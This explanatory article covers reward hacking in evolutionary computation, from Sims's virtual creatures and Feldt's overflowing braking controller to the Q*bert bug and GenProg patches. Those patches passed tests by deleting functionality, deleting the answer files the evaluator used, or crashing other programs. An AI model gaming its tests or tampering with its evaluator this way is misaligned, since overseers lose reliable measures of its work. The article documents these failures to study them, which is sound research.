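# AI safety risks in evolutionary computation: how selection pressure produces unintended behaviour

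## How evolutionary search works

Evolutionary computation is a family of search methods in which a computer repeatedly copies candidate solutions, makes random changes to the copies, and keeps the ones that score best on an automatic test. Engineers and scientists use it when they can measure how good a design is but have no formula for finding a better one. They have used it to schedule satellites, plan spacecraft missions and fit particle-physics data. It often works well, but it also regularly returns solutions that score highly and are useless.

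*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an example from lens design. Christian Gagné and his colleagues applied an evolutionary method to an optical design problem for which an earlier paper, using a different kind of algorithm, had identified two families of solutions as probably the best available. The evolved design beat them by a factor of two and met the problem's formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The specification evidently set no useful limit on thickness, presumably because no optical engineer would need one.

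### The loop

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Lehman and colleagues quote, held that evolution happens wherever things replicate, the copies vary, and some copies do better than others. A computer can meet these conditions without DNA by copying a data structure, altering the copies at random and comparing the results.

Suppose someone wants a controller that makes a legged robot walk. The search begins with a *population* of perhaps a hundred controllers, each called a *candidate*. Every candidate has a *genome*, the data structure that encodes it, such as a list of numbers that set the timing and force of each joint. The program runs each controller in a simulator and scores it, for instance by the distance the robot covers before it falls. The rule that produces this score is the *fitness function*. The numbers in the first genomes are random, so nearly every robot falls over immediately.

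Next comes *selection*: candidates with higher scores have a better chance of becoming parents. The program makes each child by *recombination* (also called crossover), which takes part of the genome from one parent and part from another, and by *mutation*, which changes a few entries at random. The children replace some or all of the old population and make up the next *generation*. The cycle then repeats until a candidate reaches the required score or the time runs out. A simple version fits in a few lines:

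```
population = N random genomes
repeat for G generations:
    for each genome in population:
        score[genome] = evaluate(genome)
    next = [a copy of the best genome]
    while next has fewer than N genomes:
        a = tournament(population, k)
        b = tournament(population, k)
        add mutate(recombine(a, b)) to next
    population = next
return the best genome found so far

tournament(population, k):
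    draw k genomes at random
    return the one with the highest score
```

The selection method in this listing is *tournament selection*. The number of entrants, k, controls the *selection pressure*, meaning how strongly a higher score raises a candidate's expected number of offspring. When k is 1, parents are chosen at random. As k grows, mediocre candidates become less likely to win. *evortran* (2025), which presents a software package for genetic algorithms in physics, recommends two entrants as a good default for many applications, because stronger pressure reduces the population's variety. *High-temperature photovoltaics for solar-electric Oberth maneuvers* (2026), a spacecraft study, also uses two entrants. Its program copies the fitter one into the next generation and replaces the other with a mutated cross between genomes.

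The steps are easy to follow by hand in OneMax, a toy problem that *Clever Algorithms* uses as its demonstration. The genome is a string of bits, and the score is the number of ones in it. Suppose two parents are 11110010 and 01011101, which score 5 each. If recombination joins the first half of the first parent to the second half of the second, the child is 11111101 and scores 7. Mutation flips bits without regard to the score, so it might change the one remaining zero to a one and reach the maximum, or flip one of the other seven bits and make the child worse. Progress comes from the next round of tournaments, which the improved children tend to win.

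The OneMax score gives the number of correct bits but not their positions. In general, only the call to `evaluate` connects the loop to the problem, and it returns only a number. This makes the method easy to apply. *The Basics*, a chapter of the textbook *Neuroevolution* by Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang, David Ha and Risto Miikkulainen (2025), contrasts it with backpropagation, the usual way to train neural networks, which needs a clearly defined error function; an evolutionary algorithm needs only some way to tell better from worse. The drawback is that the search has no other information about the candidates, so two with the same score are equally good parents, however they achieved that score.

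### The main families

Most of the families differ in what they use as a genome. *Genetic algorithms*, which John Holland introduced in the 1970s, traditionally work on strings of symbols like the ones above.

*Genetic programming* evolves computer programs, usually represented as trees whose branching points are operations and whose leaves are inputs or constants. Recombination exchanges branches between these trees. In *An effective Genetic Programming Hyper-Heuristic for Uncertain Agile Satellite Scheduling* (2026), the algorithm picks a point in each of two trees and swaps everything below it, while mutation replaces a branch with a new, randomly generated one.

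*Neuroevolution* evolves artificial neural networks. The genome holds the strengths of the connections, and in some systems the wiring plan too.

*Evolution strategies* go back to Ingo Rechenberg and work on vectors of real numbers. The simplest kind keeps the best few vectors and adds random noise to them. A more recent kind, which *The Basics* also describes, keeps one central vector $\mu$, makes $N$ noisy copies $z_1, \dots, z_N$ of it, and scores each copy with the fitness function $F$. If the noise is normally distributed with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, the update comes out as

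$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \frac{\alpha}{N\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F(z_i)\,(z_i-\mu)$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size. Each copy pulls the centre in its own direction, in proportion to its score, so the centre drifts towards the changes that scored well. No individual survives here in the way that a tournament winner does, but the dependence on $F$ is just as complete.

*Quality diversity* methods search for and keep many good solutions that differ from each other, whereas an ordinary genetic algorithm tends to converge on one. The "innovation engine" that Lehman and colleagues describe evolved pictures towards many different objectives at once, using a neural network to judge each picture. The openness that allowed a 20-metre lens also produces work that people value. The engine's developers entered some of its pictures in a juried student exhibition at the University of Wyoming, and the jury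 hung them and gave them an award.

### Breeding and survival

In all the methods described so far, someone decides in advance what counts as good. Lehman and colleagues compare this to horse breeding, where a breeder who wants fast horses lets the fast ones breed. Most engineering applications work this way.

Researchers in *artificial life*, who build evolving populations in software to study evolution, often do without a fitness function. Their digital organisms are small programs that copy themselves and compete for the resources copying requires, such as processor time or memory. Programs that copy themselves quickly leave more descendants, so selection pressure comes from the rules of the simulated world rather than from an assigned score.

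Tom Ray's Tierra, from 1990, is the classic case. Its organisms were self-replicating machine-code programs. Copying was deliberately unreliable, to produce mutations, and the system killed off the oldest programs and those that made the most errors. Ray expected to tinker for years before anything interesting happened, but a complicated ecology appeared the first time Tierra ran without crashing. It included parasites, organisms that had lost the code for copying a genome and ran a neighbour's copy of that code instead. Because they had less code to duplicate, they needed less computation to reproduce. Avida, a later, widely used platform, typically starts from a single hand-written ancestor that can only reproduce.

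Strictly speaking, such a system cannot go wrong in the way the lens design did, because there is no score for an organism to satisfy. But an experimenter usually has some purpose in running it, and survival under the rules of the simulation may not serve that purpose.

### The goal, the score and the machinery behind the score

When a result disappoints, it helps to distinguish three things. The *intended goal* is what the designer wants, and the fitness function is the written version of it. The *evaluator* is everything that produces the score: the fitness function as code, the simulator, any test files, and the machine they run on. A *loophole* is a way to score well without achieving the intended goal. It can arise from a mismatch between the goal and the fitness function, or from a fault inside the evaluator. These two problems need different repairs, and Lehman and colleagues give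 a clear example of each.

Marc Schoenauer tried to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. His fitness function was a standard geological criterion based on how well the waves align, and evolution produced layouts with very high scores. An expert found that the layouts were chaotic heaps of polyhedral rocks that nobody with experience of seismic data would accept. The account gives no sign of a calculation error, but the criterion left out most of what a geologist knows about rock.

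William Punch and a group of physicists used evolutionary search to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists had a well-tested model for calculating the energy. The search returned an arrangement with all the atoms at the same point in space, for which the model calculated an absurdly low energy. The physicists patched the model, but the next run broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Rewording the goal would not have helped, because low energy was what the researchers wanted and the fault lay in the model.

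Scoring well through either sort of loophole is called *reward hacking*. The term comes from AI safety research and covers reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) as well as evolution. Reward hacking is easy to confuse with a different failure, the *negative side effect*. In *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, Lehman (2019) distinguishes the two using the example of an office-cleaning robot. He took the example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) and changed it so that the robot's controller is evolved.

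Suppose the robot has to cross the office and knocks over an expensive vase on the way. It achieves the goal, but the broken vase is a negative side effect, which is harm that the score does not count. Now suppose the fitness function gives the robot a point for each mess it cleans up. A robot that cleans up five messes scores 5. A robot that also tips over the waste bin twenty times, and sweeps up each time, scores 25. This is reward hacking, because the robot earns the extra 20 points without making the office any cleaner, which is what the points were meant to reward.

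The two cases differ in whether the intended goal was achieved, which depends somewhat on how the goal is phrased. If the designer wanted "a clean office with everything in it intact", a robot that breaks the vase has failed, and Lehman grants that a missing penalty can be seen as the researcher's failure to express the right fitness function. The distinction is still useful in practice because the two cases need different fixes. A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, although nobody can list every fragile object in advance. The bin-tipping robot needs a different measure of success, such as how clean the office is at the end of the day.

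Nearly all the well-known evolutionary cases are reward hacking. Lehman thinks side effects hardly appear because the simulated worlds in this field are so bare. A typical one contains a wheeled robot, some walls and perhaps a light switch, so there is nothing of value to break. He expects side effects to become more common if evolved systems move into places where people live and work. Systems without a robot can also cause them. For example, a credit-scoring formula that evolved to fit past data might base its decisions on a borrower's race.

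### Where the documented cases come from

For decades these stories circulated mostly by word of mouth. A researcher who found that the population had exploited a bug would fix the bug, run the experiment again and publish the second result. To record the stories, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic asked for first-hand accounts on the field's mailing list. They received more than 90 according to the 2018 preprint, or 90 according to the journal version, and chose 32. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so the paper has 53 authors. The journal *Artificial Life* published the final version in 2020.

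The collection is the main source for the older cases. Its accounts come from the people who ran the experiments, and Lehman and colleagues describe the collection as fact-checked, so there is good reason to believe that the events happened. But it can't show how often such events happen. People with a good story were the most likely to answer the call, and the organisers then picked what they call a "greatest hits" collection. However, an unknown number of similar events went unrecorded because a bug fix is not a publishable finding. The organisers believe that the most common kind of surprise in the field is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they did select, but this is their judgement as practitioners, and they propose a survey to measure how often surprises occur.

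Not all 32 cases are failures. The organisers sorted them into four groups, and only two concern loopholes, one covering misspecified fitness functions and the other covering bugs in software or hardware that evolution exposed. The remaining two cover solutions that were better than the experimenters had thought possible, and results that turned out to resemble something in biology.

Lehman's 2019 chapter connected this material with research on AI safety, where people were already worried about reward functions that look sensible but produce perverse results. He wrote it mainly for evolutionary computation researchers, who knew reward hacking well as a laboratory nuisance but had seldom treated it as a safety problem. He pointed out that when evolution stays inside a simulator, reward hacking usually just wastes time, and researchers can patch the fitness function and run the search again.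 There is much less room for trial and error when a robot evolves among people. He left open whether evolutionary methods bring safety problems beyond those that researchers already study in other kinds of machine learning.

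## Simulated creatures and game players that exploited faults in the simulator

Karl Sims's 1994 virtual creatures are among the best-known products of evolutionary computation. Getting them to move properly took several rounds of fixes to the fitness function and the simulated physics.

### Sims's walkers, swimmers and jumpers

Each of Sims's creatures had a body of rigid blocks connected by joints. Its controller was a small network that read sensors, such as the angle of each joint, and set the forces at the joints. One genome encoded both, so body and controller evolved together. A mutation could lengthen a limb, add a new one or change the signal that drove it. Sims typically used populations of 300, kept the best fifth in each generation, and ran each experiment for 50 to 100 generations.

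To evolve walking, he scored each creature by its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would evolve limbs or snakelike movement. Lehman and colleagues report that the creatures instead grew tall and rigid, and fell over. Some turned somersaults as they fell, which kept them moving for longer.

Taller creatures can score higher because they travel farther when they fall. A uniform pole of height $h$ metres that topples without slipping moves its centre of mass sideways by $h/2$. If the score is average ground velocity over ten seconds, the pole scores $h/20$ metres per second, so a 10-metre pole would average half a metre per second with no working joints. In an early population, where the controllers are still random, evolution is much more likely to produce a larger block than several joints that push in the right order.

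The simulator modelled the fall correctly, since a real tower would fall in the same way. The mistake was that scoring began too early. A creature that starts upright has potential energy that it did nothing to acquire, and the score counted the speed it gained by falling. Sims patched this by first running each simulation without friction or joint forces until the creature's centre of mass stopped sinking, so that a tower was already lying on the ground when the test began.

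In a related experiment, pairs of creatures competed for a cube, and a tall creature could win with the same shortcut, by toppling onto it. Sims again let the bodies settle first. He also bounded each starting zone with a plane that slanted up and away from the cube, so taller creatures had to start further back.

In the swimming experiments the physics itself was at fault. A simulator advances time in small steps, and Sims at first used the Euler method, which takes the velocity and acceleration at the start of a step and assumes that they stay constant until the end of it. This is nearly true of slow movements and badly wrong for fast ones. The standard illustration is a weight that bounces on a frictionless spring with angular frequency $\omega$. Its energy should stay constant, but with time steps of length $\Delta t$ the Euler method multiplies it at every step by

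$$1+(\omega\,\Delta t)^2$$

With time steps of a hundredth of a second, a simulated weight that bounces once a second has about one and a half times its starting energy after one second, while one that bounces five times a second has about 12,000 times its starting energy.

Sims's swimmers were more complicated than a weight on a spring, but the simulator's errors also built up when they moved fast. Some evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the energy added by these errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

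The jumpers exploited a different part of the program, the code that detects and responds to collisions. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own blocks together in a certain way, an error threw it into the air.

After Sims had patched these faults, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. The simulator he described in print used a more accurate integration method, which estimates its own error and adjusts the step length. He warned readers that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any bug that leaked energy, even rounding errors, and remarked that this was an amusing but perhaps impractical way to debug a simulator. His video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* includes a reel of "bloopers" in which creatures cheat in ways he had not expected.

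### One patch, another loophole

Peter Krčah built on Sims's work with a different simulator and bred creatures to jump as high as possible. His first fitness function was the greatest height that the creature's centre of gravity reached during the test:

$$F_1=\max_t\; z_{\text{centre}}(t)$$

Most of the results were what he wanted, creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground. But the search occasionally returned a tall tower that stood still. $F_1$ measures the height of the centre of gravity, regardless of where it started, so a tower scores well without moving.

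Krčah's repair was to find the block $b$ that was closest to the ground at the start, and to score the greatest height that this block reached:

$$F_2=\max_t\; z_b(t)$$

A motionless tower now scores next to nothing, because its lowest block never leaves the ground. In the new experiments, some creatures' measured jumps improved nearly tenfold. These creatures were also extremely tall, and when Krčah watched them he saw that they were not jumping. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. At the start of the test, the creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, turning over so that the foot swung up into the air. The foot was the block that $F_2$ tracked, and how high it went depended mainly on the length of the pole.

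It isn't hard, with hindsight, to write a score that excludes both tricks. One option is to take whichever block is lowest at each moment:

$$F_3=\max_t\;\min_i\; z_i(t)$$

A creature that turns upside down gains little under $F_3$, because its head comes down as its foot goes up. Sims's published score for jumping, the maximum height of the creature's lowest part, can be read as $F_3$. But even this better definition of a jump would not have stopped creatures from exploiting the collision bug in Sims's simulator, because the bug actually lifted every block of the creature into the air.

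Krčah's two rounds show why a patch so often leads to another loophole. The patch removes one way of scoring well, so when the search runs again, the population moves towards the easiest way that remains. That may be the intended behaviour or a loophole that the old one had hidden, since a population full of towers is under little selection pressure to evolve a somersault. The cycle ends when the intended behaviour is easier to find than any remaining loophole. Sims reached that point, but William Punch's physicist collaborators gave up before reaching it, after their patched energy model failed again.

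### Soft robots and the size of the time step

In Nick Cheney's work on soft robots, the fault was in a feature meant to save computing time. His simulated robots were made of many small soft cells, and their body shapes evolved. Smaller time steps make such a simulation more accurate but slower, so the program used a rule of thumb to set their size. The rule shortened the steps as the number of cells went up, on the assumption that bodies with more cells would be less stable.

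The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them a long time step. An object falling at speed $v$ travels $v\,\Delta t$ between steps, so if $\Delta t$ is large enough, the bottom cells can end up below the ground before the program checks for a collision. The physics engine corrected this by pushing the cells upwards, which added energy that the robot had not supplied. As this repeated, the robot vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

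Cheney and his colleagues increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and changed the calculation of the time step. An important difference from Sims's swimmers, for anyone designing a test, is that Sims's simulator was equally inaccurate for every creature, whereas the accuracy of Cheney's depended on the candidate's body, so selection favoured bodies that were simulated inaccurately.

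Commercial software can contain such faults too. The 2005 video game NERO let players train a team of robots that evolved during play. Players could put up walls so that the robots would learn to find a way round them. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them climb straight up a wall and over it, because of a little-known bug in NERO's game engine, Torque. After the developers closed the loophole, the robots went round the walls.

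A simulator fault can also make a task harder. In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to steer a simulated robot arm to a target in mid-air when a change to the simulator disabled the main motor, which turned the arm towards distant targets. The search then took five times as long, but it produced networks that could turn the arm without the motor. They moved the elbow slowly away from the target and whipped it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round a little at a time. This was not reward hacking, because the arm did reach the target. The researchers discovered the disabled motor by watching the arm move, since the score alone would not have revealed it.

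### A braking controller that overflowed the force calculation

In 1997 Robert Feldt, a software researcher, used genetic programming to evolve a controller for stopping aircraft that land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the controller varies the braking pressure on the drums as the aircraft slows. The controller has to stop the aircraft quickly, but too much force can damage the hook, the cable or the airframe and injure the pilot.

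Feldt thought this was a hard problem and expected the search to need many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, and they coped even with heavy bombers. He became suspicious and looked for a bug in the evolutionary algorithm. When he found none, he checked the simulator, where the fault was in the calculation of the force when the hook catches the cable.

A computer stores a number in a fixed amount of memory, and a number too large to fit may wrap round to a small one. An unsigned 16-bit integer, for example, can hold values up to 65,535, and adding 1 to that gives zero. The evolved controllers produced forces so large that the calculation overflowed and sometimes returned a force of zero. In the simulator, zero force meant no stress on the equipment and no dangerous deceleration for the pilot, so the controller got a perfect score.

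This is the most safety-relevant of the simulator exploits, partly because the aircraft would have carried a pilot and partly because the exploit defeated what was largely a safety measure. Feldt's fitness function rewarded low stress on the aircraft and its pilot, but the overflow reversed that reward at the highest stresses. A controller that braked somewhat too hard still scored badly, but one that braked hard enough to destroy the aircraft could score better than any sound design. Selection then favoured the most violent controllers in the population because the function meant to reward gentle ones gave them the best scores.

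The exploit was also harder to see than Sims's or Krčah's. Anyone watching a tower fall over can see that it isn't walking, but a braking simulation outputs a set of figures, and these figures looked excellent. Feldt found the fault in the laboratory, before it could hurt anyone, because the figures were too good and came too early. If the overflow had been harder to trigger and had appeared only after a few hundred generations of ordinary progress, he would have had less reason to doubt the result.

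Feldt (1998) evolved programs for the same kind of system to study a way of making software reliable, which is to run several versions of a program together in the hope that they will not all fail on the same input. He produced 80 controllers and tested them on 10,000 cases. *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions* (Feldt, 1998) describes a second investigation, which used 435 controllers. The known weakness of the approach is common-mode failure, in which several versions fail together. A flaw in the simulator could plausibly cause this. Every version evolves against the same flaw and is rewarded for exploiting it, so running more versions would give little protection.

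Feldt also concluded that because evolution is so good at finding the conditions under which a program breaks, engineers can use it to look for them deliberately. His doctoral thesis, Feldt (2002), lists a 1999 paper on genetic programming as an exploratory tool in the early stages of software development. Lehman and colleagues credit this line of work as an early contribution to search-based software engineering, which applies such search methods to software testing and design.

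### Q*bert and an unknown bug

A game can serve the same role as a physics simulator. In the Atari game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms, avoids enemies, and completes a level by changing the colour of every platform. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) tested a very simple evolution strategy from the 1970s on eight Atari games, including Q*bert.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues evolved a neural network with about 1.7 million weights, which received the screen image and chose a joystick movement. At each iteration the program made 798 noisy copies of the current network and had each play one game. It then moved the network towards a weighted average of the 50 highest-scoring copies. They did three training runs per game, each on 400 processors for ten hours.

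Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe two strange ways of playing Q*bert that their evolved networks learned. In one, the network collects some points and then stops trying to finish the level. It waits until an enemy is right beside it and jumps off the pyramid. The enemy follows and dies, which earns points, and the network repeats the manoeuvre for as long as the game allows. Two accounts disagree about why this works. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the player loses a life, but the points for the enemy are enough to earn an extra one. Lehman and colleagues, who have Chrabaszcz and Hutter among their co-authors, call it a known bug and say that the game fails to count the jump as a lost life. If the first account is right, the program worked as written and the loophole is in the rules of the game. In either case, the strategy was possible only because the experimenters let each test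 game continue after a death, so that the networks could learn strategies that extended over several lives.

The other behaviour depends on a bug that nobody seems to have known about. The network completes the first level and then hops about in a way that looks random. The game fails to move on to the second level. Instead, the platforms start to blink, and the network gains points rapidly until the time limit. According to Lehman and colleagues, even the original developers of Q*bert, who had worked on a different version of the game, were unaware of the bug after decades of play. Lehman and colleagues put the previous best score at around 24,000 points and the new one at nearly a million. The game's own counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over many times.

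Only the best games scored nearly a million. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested the final network from the best training run 30 times, with small differences in how each game began, and in 22 games it failed to trigger the bug and scored low. Its mean score was 263,242, plus or minus 433,050, and came almost entirely from the other eight games, in which the player never reached the second level. A reader who saw only that mean would wrongly conclude that the method played Q*bert about ten times better than anything before it. The other two training runs averaged about 16,700 and 5,100.

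Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the score was for. Chrabaszcz and colleagues present it as a strength of evolution strategies, which can find solutions that the usual reinforcement learning methods miss, and the network did exactly what the experiment rewarded. But the score is useless as a measure of skill at Q*bert. The same method also got stuck on easy problems. In Seaquest, a submarine game, most runs settled on diving to the bottom and shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out. This scored far better than random play, but those runs never learned to surface for air. Finding the Q*bert bug was therefore a matter of luck, and it happened in one run out of three, but once a network had found the bug, selection spread the behaviour.

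An evolved player can also exploit a fault in an opponent's program. Miikkulainen's 1997 graduate class on AI at the University of Texas at Austin ended with a tournament of five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network with an output encoding that allowed very large coordinates. It won many of its games by opening with a move to a very distant square. The other programs expanded their representation of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

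### Wrong physics and missing knowledge

Some of these results depended on faults in the simulator and would not happen outside it. Sims's twitching swimmers would get nowhere in real water, and Feldt's highest-scoring controllers would have wrecked the aircraft. A better simulator fixes this problem, and engineers who build what they have evolved discover the fault when the hardware behaves differently. Other results, such as the falling towers and flipping poles, would happen the same way in reality. Even perfect simulated physics would not have changed their scores, so the designer had to change what the score measured.

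Christian Gagné's 20-metre lens belongs in the same category as the towers. Nothing in the account suggests that the optical calculation was wrong, and the lens would presumably have worked as specified if anyone could have made it. Marc Schoenauer's heaps of underground rock belong there too, but they were less obviously absurd than a 20-metre lens. The experimenters were delighted with the rock layouts until a specialist in seismic data saw them.

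Lehman and colleagues group the lens and the rocks with Punch's superposed carbon atoms because in each case the fitness function left out something that experts take for granted. The carbon case fits this group less neatly, because the fault was in the simulated physics, but it arose in much the same way as the lens case. When the physicists asked why the algorithm had broken the laws of physics, Punch's team asked why the physics model had not ruled out the case. The physicists had presumably tested the model on arrangements of atoms that a physicist might propose, and no physicist would propose stacking them all in one place. An evolutionary search is not limited to such arrangements, so it can easily reach ones on which nobody has tested the model.

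## Program repair that passed the tests without fixing the program

In most of the cases so far, the candidates were bodies, controllers or players that acted only inside a simulator or a game. In automated program repair, each candidate is an ordinary program that can write files and start other programs, and its score comes from tests that run on the same machine.

### How GenProg looks for a patch

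Westley Weimer, ThanhVu Nguyen, Claire Le Goues and Stephanie Forrest introduced GenProg in 2009. It takes a faulty C program and a suite of tests. At least one test fails because of the bug, and the passing tests represent behaviour that the repair must preserve.

GenProg first records which statements run during the failing tests, because the fault probably lies among them. It then makes a population of variants by deleting statements there, or by inserting or swapping in statements from elsewhere in the same program. It writes no new code, on the assumption that a program which gets something wrong in one place often gets it right in another. Each variant is compiled and run on the tests, and its fitness is a weighted count of the tests it passes:

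$$F(c)=w_{\text{keep}}\,P_{\text{keep}}(c)+w_{\text{bug}}\,P_{\text{bug}}(c)$$

Here $P_{\text{keep}}$ is the number of tests a variant passes among those the original program passed, and $P_{\text{bug}}$ is the number it passes among those the original failed. High-scoring variants become parents, and the search ends when a variant passes every test or time runs out. Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues (2012) used populations of 40 and at most ten generations in their large evaluation, with ten parallel runs for each bug.

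### Tests that a broken program can pass

*Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, a conference talk (Weimer, 2013), describes what happened when GenProg used tests written to catch programmers' mistakes as a fitness function. One of GenProg's first subjects was nullhttpd, a small web server with a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a server. The suite had five tests of ordinary behaviour, such as fetching a page, and one for the security hole. GenProg closed the hole by removing support for POST. When the team added a sixth test of ordinary behaviour, GenProg produced a good repair.

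MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked only whether the output was in sorted order. GenProg's repair made the program return an empty list every time. This passed the tests because an empty list has no items out of order. The tests didn't check that the output contained exactly the items of the input, which a correct sort also requires.

In another project, the experimenters limited each program's processor time to stop variants stuck in an endless loop. GenProg produced programs that slept forever. Because a sleeping program uses almost no processor time, these programs never reached the limit, and a test harness with no separate limit on elapsed time would wait for them indefinitely.

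Weimer advised checking whether an empty program, an endless loop or a program that always crashes could pass each test. Many real tests fail this check. For example, a program that prints nothing passes a test that only checks that some forbidden text is missing from the output, and a program that crashes immediately passes a test that only checks that it finishes within ten seconds.

### The deleted answer files

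The empty list and the sleeping programs exploited gaps in a fixed evaluator, but in a project on repairing assembly code, a candidate altered the evaluator. The fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, stored in text files, and gave higher scores to smaller differences. According to Lehman and colleagues, after several generations many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although their code was visibly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files of correct output when it ran, which caused the comparison to give perfect scores to that candidate and all its peers.

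Selection depends on differences between scores. If 40 candidates all have different scores, and each parent is chosen by a tournament of two, drawn with replacement, the best candidate wins a given tournament with probability $1-(39/40)^2$, or about 4.9%, and the worst with probability $(1/40)^2$, or about 0.06%. This makes the best candidate 79 times as likely as the worst to become a parent. Once all the scores are equal, every candidate has a probability of 1/40. A larger tournament would not help, because no candidate would score higher than the others. From then on, the loop copies and mutates candidates at random, even though its records list them all as perfect solutions.

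This also makes the exploit harder to trace than the ones in Karl Sims's simulator. An experimenter could find those by watching a winner, because every creature that scored well by twitching visibly twitched. Here, a candidate could get a perfect score without containing any code that deletes files, because it was tested after the deletion. The candidate that deleted the files had no advantage over those tested after it, so selection neither spread the behaviour nor removed it. Restoring the files would not be enough to save the run, since any parents selected in the meantime had been selected on worthless scores.

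Weimer's talk gives a slightly different version, in which the program deleted the trusted output and printed nothing itself. Printing nothing would matter if the comparison treated a missing file as an empty one. Lehman and colleagues report the effect on the other candidates. Their account is short but first-hand, since the co-authors include Weimer, Forrest and Eric Schulte, the three who ran the project.

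### Damage to other programs

Some GenProg variants caused problems outside the repair task. Weimer lists programs that killed the command shell that had started them, and others that sent the developers so much email that Amazon, whose servers GenProg was using, warned the team that it looked like a spammer. Others claimed memory in an endless loop until Linux began shutting down processes to free some, sometimes including GenProg itself. Nothing suggests that this behaviour improved the variants' scores. It was an accident of random mutation, and the team responded by confining the variants more tightly.

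In Risto Miikkulainen's five-in-a-row tournament, by contrast, the damage helped the player that caused it, because opponents that ran out of memory forfeited the match. The evolved player crashed them by opening with a distant move. It was based on an earlier neural network for Othello, and its outputs used an exponential function so that it could select from a wide range of squares. Exponentials grow quickly, and an input of 14 gives about 1.2 million. An opponent that stored every square of a board 1.2 million squares on each side, at one byte per square, would need about 1.4 terabytes.

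The player earned points by crashing its opponents. Deleting the answer files raised every program's score, but crashing an opponent raised only the attacker's, and selection favours such behaviour for as long as the opponents remain vulnerable. It is hard to say that the player broke a rule, because the board had no edge. The opponents' programmers had assumed that nobody would play a million squares away from the other pieces.

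### How many reported repairs were correct

These anecdotes don't show how common such false repairs were. Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues had reported that GenProg fixed 55 of 105 defects in eight open-source programs, including the programming languages PHP and Python. For *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues downloaded GenProg's patches, applied them and reran the programs. They called a patch *plausible* if the patched program gave the right output on every test in the suite, and *correct* if the patch removed the defect. For every plausible patch they judged incorrect, they wrote a new test that exposed the fault.

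They also examined RSRepair, which uses random search, and AE, a deterministic system that learns during the run which patches to try first. The numbers in the table are counts of defects.

| System | Reported as fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |

GenProg often produced several patches for one defect. Of its 414 reported patches, 110 were plausible and 5 were correct. However, 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to what the software did, so GenProg had fewer than 105 real bugs to repair.

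Of GenProg's 414 patches, 304 were ruled out before anyone considered whether they were correct, because they failed the tests they were supposed to have passed. For libtiff, a library for image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program had ended with exit code 0, the conventional signal for success, and did not check its output.

For PHP, the fault was in GenProg's own test harness. When a program ends on Unix, the system returns a number whose upper eight bits hold the exit code, while the lower bits record whether the program crashed. The harness discarded the lower bits, so a crash could look like a success. Weimer had already described this fault in 2013. A second fault was that the harness used the patched version of PHP to run PHP's test script, which is written in PHP. A patch that broke PHP could therefore also break the test script, which might then report a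 pass. As with the deleted files, the candidate had become part of its own evaluator.

The 110 plausible patches passed the tests, but 104 of them amounted to a single deletion of functionality, such as removing a block of code or returning early from a function. This happens when the only test of a feature is the one that reveals its bug. Deleting the feature makes that test pass, and no other test fails. One patch to gzip, a compression program, left it unable to decompress any non-empty file. In libtiff, the patches removed a faulty integer overflow check instead of correcting it, which reopened an old security hole that allowed remote attackers to run their own code.

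Because so many of the patches only removed functionality, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a simpler system that can only remove functionality, and expected it to be at least as effective. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct patches for 3, doing at least as well as GenProg on both counts.

Evolution had little to work with on these problems. For most of the defects only one test failed, so the original program was already one test short of a perfect score, and no partial repair could score anything in between. RSRepair's random search reportedly found its patches faster. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) adds that plausible but incorrect patches are relatively abundant. Suppose the space contains $n_c$ correct patches and $n_w$ incorrect ones that also pass, and the search is equally likely to reach any of them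 first. The probability that the accepted patch is correct is then

$$\frac{n_c}{n_c+n_w}$$

A faster search does not change this fraction. So the false repairs are poor evidence that evolution is unusually good at finding loopholes. Random search also produced them, because it accepted patches based on the same tests.

Better tests reduce $n_w$, so Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that caught the incorrect patches, and reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them incorrect. After they added two more tests, it produced none. On nullhttpd one extra test had been enough for a good repair, but on these larger programs GenProg usually could not make a correct patch. Another repair system could represent correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could make only 3 of those patches. Weimer had said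 in his talk that the quality of a repair is the minimum of the quality of the technique and the quality of the test suite.

### Scoring patches on tests the search never saw

Another way to measure the problem is to hold some tests back from the repair tool. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) did this with student homework from an introductory C course. Le Goues, one of GenProg's creators, was a co-author, so the study was partly an examination of her own tool.

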